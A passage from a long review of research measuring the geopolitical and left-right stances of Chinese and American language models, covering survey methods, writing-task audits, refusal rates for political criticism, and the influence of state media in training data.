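| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | -0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | -0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | -0.99 | 1.18 |
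| Taiwan | +0.82 | -0.68 | 1.50 |

(BRICS is the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad.)

The gap is widest on Taiwan because the American models support the American side there, while they oppose it on the dollar. In the table, the Chinese models are less favourable to China's side on Taiwan than on the dollar. Guey and colleagues confirmed this pattern by subtracting each model's average on the two economic subjects from its average on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. The difference was 1.09 for the American models and 0.10 for the Chinese ones.

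Each subject was tested with a single pair of statements, so the labels in the table are broader than the questions. Someone can support Taiwan and still think that a formal American commitment would provoke a crisis, but the scoring counts that view as pro-Chinese. A model also scores as pro-Chinese on the dollar if it selects the statement that China's search for alternatives is legitimate diversification, which is not a particularly Chinese opinion.

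Subject, developer origin and query language each account for about 9% of the variation in the scores. The researchers call the three "near-equal", but this depends on which subjects they chose. About two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and most of that comes from differences between models from the same country and random variation in repeated answers.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models disagreed on territorial disputes, though not strictly by country of origin. Only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands, and only they sided with Russia against Japan over the Kuril Islands. Every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers reworded a question, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. Given Mistral's readiness to agree in Guey and colleagues' study, its apparent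 support for China and Russia may be acquiescence.

### What five models against five can establish

Every Chinese model scored below every American model. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, only two of which put the five lowest scores in one group. If developer origin made no difference, the probability of such a complete separation would be 2 ÷ 252, or 0.8%. This is good evidence that the groups differ, but it does not show by how much, since the probability would be the same if they were barely apart. GLM and Gemini differ by only 0.07.

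The test also cannot show why the groups differ, because the models come from different companies, which choose different training data, model sizes and post-training methods. Guey and colleagues therefore describe the link with origin as an association. They treat the sample as having one model per developer, but two of the American models come from OpenAI, so the American group represents only four companies. The only European model is the one that agrees with nearly everything.

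Abstentions pose a separate problem. Some models ignored the four options and wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4o-mini then classified. If the text took no side or refused to answer, the researchers scored it as 0. Such responses made up 7% of the total, but 58% of Seed's. On Taiwan, Seed scored +0.02 in English and -1.84 in Mandarin, and 53.5% of its answers were neutral. These figures imply that it almost always declined to take a side in English but almost always took one in Mandarin.

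Scoring an abstention as 0 treats it as a moderate opinion, which it may not be, so the researchers repeated the analysis without abstentions. Seed's net bias went from -0.72 to -1.70 and the Chinese average from -0.746 to -0.97. The two groups still did not overlap. The main result does not depend on how abstentions are handled, but Seed's position relative to the other Chinese models does.

A score of 0 can mean that a model declined to answer, as Seed did in English, or that its answers cancelled out, as Qwen's did on Taiwan in English, where it scored 0.00 without giving a single neutral answer. Researchers need to look at the separate answers as well as the average to tell whether a model is balanced.

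### Whether the difference extends to left and right

Guey and colleagues also tried their method on questions about cultural values, such as whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy. Every model leaned towards autonomy. The Chinese models averaged -0.35 and the American models -0.32, where negative scores favour autonomy. On balanced English questions about relations between the United States and China, the same two groups had differed by about 0.69. The cultural test was small, because each model's 256 responses also covered a set of scientific questions, but it suggests that a difference over geopolitics need not extend to other subjects.

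A larger comparison had a similar result. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two established surveys of moral and social values, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

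Most research on whether models lean left or right uses the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from -10 to 10. Models tend to land in the libertarian-left quarter wherever they were developed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 96.3% of models landed there.

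Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, gave the test to 15 models in up to 33 languages. In a separate experiment in English, they told each model to answer as a citizen of each of 50 countries. On average, a model's results lay at a distance of 3.15 from its own central position when the language varied and 1.24 when the assigned nationality varied, so changing the language affected its answers more.

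Developer origin had no clear effect. In the English experiment, the five Chinese models were slightly further into the libertarian left than the eight American models, averaging -3.70 on the economic axis and -3.98 on the social axis, compared with -2.65 and -2.62. When the language varied, the Chinese models were slightly closer to the centre than the American ones. All five Chinese models were versions of Qwen, so the comparison covers only one Chinese company.

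Some of the language effect in this study is probably due to error. The researchers used machine translation, and every model that completed the test in Thai answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which is more likely a translation fault than a political opinion. Many models also failed to complete the test in some languages. If a model handles a language poorly and answers almost at random, its score will move towards the centre, which can look like moderation.

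Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by using the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test. They compared three OpenAI models with Qwen and Mistral Large. Fourteen of the 15 combinations of model and language fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, and the exception was the old GPT-3.5 in French. But between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed when the language changed from English to Spanish or French.

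In English, Qwen was the most left-wing of the five models on the economic axis, at -6.28. In French its score barely changed, to -5.96, but three of the other models moved left past it, making it the second least left-wing. A researcher who tested the models only in English would therefore conclude that the Chinese model was further left than every Western model, while one who tested them only in French would conclude that it was further left than only GPT-3.5.

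The researchers then tested how far these shifts depended on the questionnaire. With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 most robust shifts between languages remained. Rewording the statements changed the results more. GPT-3.5's move to the economic right in Spanish, originally 2.13 points, disappeared, while Qwen showed a new leftward shift of 1.47 points. A different political test also produced differences between languages, but not the same ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from voting-advice questionnaires, on which six models gave nearly the same answers in five Western European languages. The language effect is therefore well established for the Political Compass, but its direction is hard to predict and other tests may not show it.

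Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, likewise found that models answered the same Political Compass statements differently in different languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more left-wing and libertarian in every model family tested, including Qwen. Comparing a small Chinese model with a large American one could therefore suggest a national difference that is actually due to size.

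### American surveys and European parliaments

The broadest regional comparison comes from Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*. They tested 43 models released in 2023 and 2024, of which 19 were American, 17 Chinese, five French and two Emirati. The questions came from American opinion surveys and covered abortion, immigration, the presidential election and which party handles various issues better. The researchers scored each model from -1 (consistently Republican) to +1 (consistently Democratic), using this formula:

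score = (Democratic answers - Republican answers) ÷ all answers × (1 - inconsistency)

Inconsistency is 0 if the model always gives the same kind of answer and 1 if its answers are spread evenly over the Democratic, Republican and neutral categories. Eight Democratic answers and two Republican ones give a score of 0.6 before the correction for inconsistency and 0.33 after it.

The average score was 0.23, slightly to the Democratic side, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between region and left-right position. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM2.5 both scored the maximum of 1.00, while Google's Gemma 2 and the Chinese model GLM-4 were among the three lowest, at -0.39 and -0.33.

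This result is weaker than it looks. Finding no significant link does not prove that there is no difference, especially since six of the Chinese and Emirati models gave too few valid answers to classify. The questions were also American, and a Chinese developer has much less reason to care how its model answers a question about Republicans and immigration than one about Taiwan.

Peng and colleagues found regional differences in how much concern the models expressed about less divisive subjects, such as discrimination and climate change. Chinese and Emirati models were less likely than American ones to fall into the group most concerned with social justice. But this analysis divided only 34 models into four groups, the smallest with five members, so a few models could change the result.

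*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* replaced survey questions with 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The models included several from the United States, DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. The researchers modeled how parties' votes related to their scores in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, then used the same relationship to estimate the models' scores.

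The models clustered together in all three countries regardless of where they were developed, including NorskGPT, built for Norwegian, and Aguila, built for Spanish. Most models became less likely to support a motion when the researchers attributed it to a right-conservative or far-right party, but NorskGPT and Aguila did not particularly favor parties from their own countries. Most of the models were small and are now old, so newer ones may differ more from one another.

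The motions cover far more of politics than a questionnaire does, but they have no reversed versions. A model that votes for nearly every motion will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions, whatever its stance. This could help explain why the models in the Dutch results voted most often with left-wing parties, yet the mapping placed them near the middle of the GAL-TAN scale, between 5 and 6, while the progressive parties scored between 1 and 2. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they rephrased the instructions, but they did not test reversed motions.

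The tendency to agree probably does not fully explain the libertarian-left results on the Political Compass. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with its statements negated. The model stayed in the libertarian-left quarter but appeared substantially more centrist. This suggests that it does lean that way, but that the original wording exaggerated how far.

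On present evidence, models developed in different countries differ much more clearly on relations between the United States and China than on domestic left-right questions. No study has yet made the fairest comparison, which would put a large set of domestic questions to many Chinese and American models with every statement reversed.

### Questionnaires and ordinary use

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against using questionnaires at all. They found that ten of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had forced models to choose an option. When they didn't force a choice, all ten models they tested often gave no valid answer, usually explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. They argued that forcing a model to take sides reveals little about it if it would not normally do so.

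Röttger and colleagues also found that trivial changes to the prompt changed the models' answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a statement, moved it from -1.5 to -3.2 on the economic axis and from -1.9 to -4.4 on the social axis. When they asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. They recommended that researchers limit their claims to the settings they test.

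The models in that study are now old, and outright refusal has become less of an obstacle. Levy Yeyati and colleagues got usable answers to 99.8% of their questions. The finding that answers are unstable holds up better, as their rewording experiment shows.

Guey and colleagues agree that a single forced choice is unreliable, but reply that a balanced pair cancels out the effects of the format. This answers part of the criticism well. The changes that Röttger and colleagues observed between multiple-choice and written answers all went from agreement to disagreement, as one would expect if the multiple-choice format encouraged acquiescence, and reversed statements would correct for that. But Guey and colleagues varied only the instructions around each statement and never reworded the statement itself, so their results could still depend on its wording.

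The other part of the criticism still applies to forced-choice questions, because people do not normally ask these models to choose among four labels. A model that disagrees with a statement about Taiwan on a questionnaire may still present both sides when a student asks for an essay on the subject, or may take a position that the questionnaire did not offer.

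## Differences in essays, letters and reports that models write

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3) for the kinds of writing that users request, such as a letter to a boss, an outline for a report or the plot of a novel, each about a political issue. They then measured whether each text favoured or criticised its subject.

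The researchers looked for issues in 13,374 news articles, written by American outlets about China and by Chinese outlets about the United States. Software grouped the articles by subject, and the researchers picked 30 issues concerning each country. The Chinese issues include Tibet, cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, and the American ones include gun violence, Boeing's safety failures and the plan to annex Greenland. Many are unflattering because each country's issues came from the other country's press. A model's average favourability towards China therefore means little by itself, but comparing two models on the same issues is fair.

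The researchers combined the 60 issues with 100 writing templates, three framings and two languages to produce 36,000 prompts for each model. The templates came from IssueBench, a collection based on real users' requests, and the researchers translated them into Chinese by hand. The paper's test statistics imply that its stance figures cover 12,000 responses per model, the number a single framing would produce.

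### One judge for every text

A judge model gave each text one of six labels: only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, only critical or refusal. To choose the judge, Lim and Röttger had people label 500 responses, half in English and half in Chinese. Two annotators labelled each response and a third settled disagreements. The annotators agreed well but not perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.772 for English and 0.761 for Chinese.

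Six candidate models then labelled the same 500 responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels best, with an F1 score of 0.809 in English and 0.802 in Chinese. This version of F1 averages the scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Mistral Medium 3 did equally well in English but scored 0.755 in Chinese, while a version of Qwen scored 0.708 in English and 0.764 in Chinese. Because Gemini was picked as the best of six on the same responses used to score it, its scores overstate its accuracy, though probably only slightly.

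Using one judge avoids the main weakness of Buyl and colleagues' study, in which every model rated its own descriptions, but the judge can still be biased. Suppose it labels 10% of neutral Chinese texts as favourable but makes no such mistake in English. If half of all texts are neutral, every model will appear five percentage points too favourable in Chinese. This would create a false language effect but barely change the comparison between developers within Chinese. That comparison would be distorted more if the judge labelled official Chinese phrases as neutral when people would call them favourable, and Chinese models used such phrases more often. Lim and Röttger report the judge's accuracy by language but not by the origin of the model that wrote the text, so their check cannot rule this out.

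### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

To compare two sets of labels, Lim and Röttger used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose model P writes 60% favourable, 30% neutral and 10% critical texts about an issue, while model Q writes 30%, 40% and 30%. The first step is to average the two, which gives a midpoint M of 45%, 35% and 20%. The divergence is then the average distance of P and Q from M:

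JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q ln(q ÷ m)

For P, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6 ÷ 0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.35) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.057. For Q, it is 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.35) + 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.053. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.055. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. Swapping the two distributions, which would make P the more critical model, would not change the divergence.

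The example uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the same shares would give 0.080, so the base matters when comparing figures. Lim and Röttger do not state which base they used, but their results for Tibet suggest they used natural logarithms. Their chi-square statistics for Tibet (another measure of how far two sets of counts differ) imply an average divergence of at least 0.46 in base 2, which is higher than the 0.414 they report.

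Across all issues, the mean divergence was 0.0663 between the two languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. The typical effect of developer origin was therefore about as large as the difference between P and Q. The mean effect of language was larger by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and both effects varied greatly from issue to issue.

### Which issues divide the models

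Language had the larger effect on 19 of the 30 issues about China, and origin had the larger effect on 20 of the 30 about the United States. These are some of the clearest cases, with US policy on Taiwan added for comparison:

| Issue | Effect of origin (JSD) | Effect of language (JSD) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| US approach to pandemics | 0.099 | 0.030 |
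| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.088 | 0.224 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| China's response to COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.010 | 0.211 |

The model's origin had its two largest effects in the study on texts about Tibet and the Uyghurs. Each was more than twice the effect of language, and together they accounted for over a third of the total effect of origin on the 30 Chinese issues. The results for Tibet and the Uyghurs contradict the paper's abstract, which states that language dominates on Chinese issues, particularly those involving sovereignty and human rights. On most other subjects, a Chinese and an American model asked in the same language wrote fairly similar texts.

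Some of the language effect may come from translation. In English, "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation, but the Chinese phrase in the prompts is closer to a drive for influence abroad. A model that wrote a critical text for the English prompt and a favourable one for the Chinese prompt may have been answering two different questions. This problem does not affect the comparison between developers, because all four models received the same wording.

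The label shares also show the direction of the differences. On Chinese issues, the proportion of wholly favourable texts from DeepSeek rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese, compared with a rise from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama. But GPT-4o-mini's rise, from 6.0% to 22.1%, was much closer to DeepSeek's than to Llama's. Counting the labels from +2 (only favourable) to -2 (only critical) and leaving out refusals gives these averages:

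| Issues and language | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese issues, in English | -0.35 | -0.17 |
| Chinese issues, in Chinese | +0.11 | +0.55 |
| American issues, in English | +0.13 | -0.07 |
| American issues, in Chinese | +0.28 | -0.13 |

The gap between American and Chinese models is about 0.2 in English and more than 0.4 in Chinese, regardless of which country the issues concern. The gap was also wider in Chinese on Guey and colleagues' forced-choice questions, so the pattern does not depend on the multiple-choice format.

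Lim and Röttger's conclusion that prompts in Chinese favour China and disfavour the United States holds only for the Chinese models. The American models became more favourable on both Chinese and American issues when prompted in Chinese. Some of the "American" issues are really about China, such as panda diplomacy and the summit between China, Japan and South Korea, which may partly explain this. Like Guey and colleagues, Lim and Röttger do not claim that a model's origin causes the differences, and they tested only two models per country.

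The difference between a model's outputs in two languages is a poor measure of how favourable the model is to a country. *Cross-Model Audit*, a web page that accompanies the study by Waight and colleagues, notes that a model favourable to China in both languages will show little difference between them, and gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example.

### Questions that name no country

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, looked for political content in answers to questions that, unlike the prompts in Lim and Röttger's study, name neither China nor the United States. They had a model turn each of 1,200 news stories circulating in Taiwan into a general question. A story about layoffs at a factory, for example, might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high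 each question in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, which produced 7,200 answers.

GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features, such as alignment with state narratives and the use of slogans. An answer counted as "propaganda" if it scored at least 1 on any feature. A separate question covered hostility to the United States.

| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
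|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

In Chinese, the models differ clearly in hostility to the United States but less clearly in propaganda. GPT-4o labeled 82 of DeepSeek's answers in simplified Chinese as propaganda, compared with 58 of the OpenAI model's. A human annotator who checked a sample accepted 80% of the propaganda labels for DeepSeek and 87% of those for the OpenAI model, which would reduce the counts to about 66 and 50. In traditional Chinese, the difference is small enough to be chance. Language made far more difference than the choice of model, since the OpenAI model went from two propaganda answers in English to 58 in simplified Chinese.

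Huang and colleagues call DeepSeek an "invisible loudspeaker" for official narratives and give examples of it adding official Chinese terms that the question had not used. But more than 90% of DeepSeek's answers in simplified Chinese received no propaganda label, even under a rule that allowed the label for a single mild sign. The study also uses only one model from each country.

### Swedish politics as a test outside the dispute

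If developer origin shapes a model's politics in general, Chinese and American models should also differ on matters in which neither country has a stake. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models before Sweden's election of September 2026. Four were American (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok), one was Chinese (DeepSeek) and one was French (Mistral). The study combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires, with 77 IssueBench templates and three framings to make Swedish prompts, and the models wrote 148,302 texts in response.

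As in Lim and Röttger's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts. The researchers averaged the labels into a score for each model on each proposal, from -2 (wholly critical) to +2 (wholly favourable). When they asked for texts about introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 wholly favourable texts, one mostly favourable, 25 neutral, 17 mostly critical and 20 wholly critical, which gave it a score of -0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

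Overall, Grok differed most from the other models. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.82 for both Claude and Gemini. Grok was the only model that clearly supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of -0.03 for the rest), and it supported deportation, prison sentences for children and a ban on burqas in public more strongly than the others did.

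Some of Grok's apparent conservatism may come from a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. Bruinsma and colleagues give a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt, but this wording invites a favourable answer, and Grok wrote wholly favourable texts more consistently than any other model. This tendency could raise its score on deportation even if it had no conservative stance. It cannot explain why Grok opposed creating a third legal gender but strongly supported repealing the existing law on gender recognition, since both positions are conservative.

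The comparison with the Swedish parties is less informative. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. The method also favours moderate parties. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, and so appear closest to the party with the mildest positions.

The judge's accuracy on Swedish texts remains uncertain because the researchers had not finished comparing its labels with human ones. Results from one Chinese model also do not show that all Chinese models resemble their American rivals on Swedish politics. Still, the largest difference in the study was between models from American companies. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Moa Johansson, who links Grok's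 results to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. If she is right, the difference comes from who runs the company rather than where it is based.

However, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Chinese models recited China's official positions instead of answering questions about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country. Most of the Swedish proposals are less likely to trigger this behaviour because they concern taxes, schools, crime and welfare.

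### Refusing to criticise leaders

A model can also influence what people write by refusing to help. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand (*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, ABC News). The article covered *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek, so it allows only a limited comparison between models developed in different countries.

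The Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The rates for seven of the ten models show how much they varied:

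| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |

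The DeepSeek models fall in the middle of the range of the American models. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, while Grok refused nothing. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from the same company, also behaved quite differently from each other.

Reviewers agreed closely on which responses were refusals (alpha of 0.964), and the automatic classifier agreed with them 97% of the time. But the rates in the table pool five restrictive countries, which could hide a particular reluctance by DeepSeek to criticise Chinese leaders. The Board also asked only in English and reached every model through Google's or Microsoft's servers, so DeepSeek's own app may refuse more.

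Lim and Röttger's results suggest that the subject matters here too. The Chinese models they tested refused about 21% of requests to write about Chinese foreign surveillance, compared with 1.5% for the American models. For most other issues, the rates were below 3% in both groups. Some more recent models from both countries refuse often. *Model Audit*, another page accompanying Waight and colleagues' study, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of its test prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

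### Current models and their settings

Most of the models above are now old. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published an audit of current models, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). Ozerov asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages or scripts and let them answer freely. He scored each model from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

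The six models with the strongest pro-China lean in the main ranking of 25 are all Chinese, led by the old DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Lower down, the groups overlap. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, ranks above four Chinese models, and three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, rank above MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Among the 110 possible pairings of the ten Chinese models with the 11 American ones, the Chinese model has the stronger pro-China lean in 106. Origin predicts the order well, but it is a poor guide to how far a particular Chinese model leans. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations among its evidence.

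Chinese models also differ in how they express their political lean. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but most other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position instead. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the difference between developers.

The audit defines a pro-China lean broadly, to include agreeing with official positions, describing the Chinese government positively by Western liberal standards, and siding with government authority. A model that agreed with an official claim because the claim was true would presumably still get a higher pro-China score. The ranking is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

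Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences between languages were much larger for Chinese models. Ozerov suspected that models were using the language to predict what kind of answer the user expected. To test this, he added an instruction stating that a company in a particular country was using the model. Mentioning the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean, and some models became more favourable to China when the instruction mentioned mainland China. A researcher who names an American university at the start of a prompt could therefore change the answers unintentionally.

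Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led them to reason more often about how they were expected to answer. Chinese models typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often when run inside software for coding agents, which lets a model carry out tasks instead of just chatting. A political lean measured in essays may therefore be larger or smaller when the same model returns one-word labels or works through a folder of speeches.

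Ozerov also tested decision models, which companies build for quick classification and other short, structured outputs. These models assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. This test is the part of the audit closest to labelling, although assigning a probability to a political claim is still a stance.

Some Western companies have built decision models on Chinese ones. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises an Australian report that such models tend to remove jokes about Xi when moderating a discussion board, and to pass over job candidates who support independence for Xinjiang. Leybovich's *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (2026) compares how strongly models recommended restricting requests about China and similar requests about other places. His company, Hirundo, sells a remedy, so it has an interest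 in finding a problem. On a 100-point scale, a Qwen-based model from the American company Perplexity rated the requests about China 16 points higher. The difference was 5.1 points for Google's decision model and -0.2 for OpenAI's.

Leybovich attributes the bias in Perplexity's model to Alibaba's Qwen, not to Perplexity's own data. Classifying models by the seller's country would put this one in the American group even though, if he is right, its treatment of Chinese subjects came from Alibaba.

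## How training data, fine-tuning and national rules produce the differences

The country where a company is based can affect a model's answers indirectly, through the text the company collects and how it filters that text, the people and rules behind post-training, and the market the model is meant for. A company that wants Chinese users, for example, has to satisfy Chinese regulators. A company can also add filters to its app that block or replace answers after the model has written them.

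None of these factors follows national borders exactly. American companies train on Chinese web pages, and Perplexity built its decision model on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies in the same country can also make different choices, as Alibaba and Baidu appear to have done. Where a model was developed can therefore predict a difference without explaining it. To find the cause, researchers need to vary one stage of development while holding the others fixed, which they can rarely do with commercial models.

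### Chinese state media in web text

Waight and colleagues argue that a government that controls its country's media also shapes the online text that developers collect, and so influences models that foreign companies train on that text. They tested this in six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

The researchers collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of text with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from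 known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

The same researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that such content is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes copies of the content anywhere on the web, but only the Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they also searched for text that matched Wikipedia articles, the ratio was still 12.

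OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so CulturaX shows only what they could have used. The researchers therefore picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state-coordinated articles. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and checked how closely the models reproduced the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the companies had trained on such text, but it does not show how much they used, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

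### Adding state media to a model's training

The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model's stance. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer from a Llama model given no extra Chinese text.

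After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China is a democracy and used the official term "people's democracy". The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to some extent in English.

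This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data, and so the only one to show directly that state media can cause a change in stance. The effect on a commercial model could be much smaller, because the new articles came at the end of Llama's pretraining and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

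### Asking in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

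With models as judges and a larger set of questions, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions that real users had written about Xi or the Communist Party, and the Chinese answers were again more favourable.

These audits changed only the language, so they show that language affects the answers but not that state media is the reason. Chinese text that no official wrote may also be more favourable to China than English text is, and training on ordinary Chinese web pages did make Llama's answers somewhat more favourable. The state media explanation therefore depends on combining the audits with the training experiment.

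The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's government in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more favourable in English.

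This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. The pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages do not produce more positive answers in general. The pattern remained when they compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

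### The same tests on newer models

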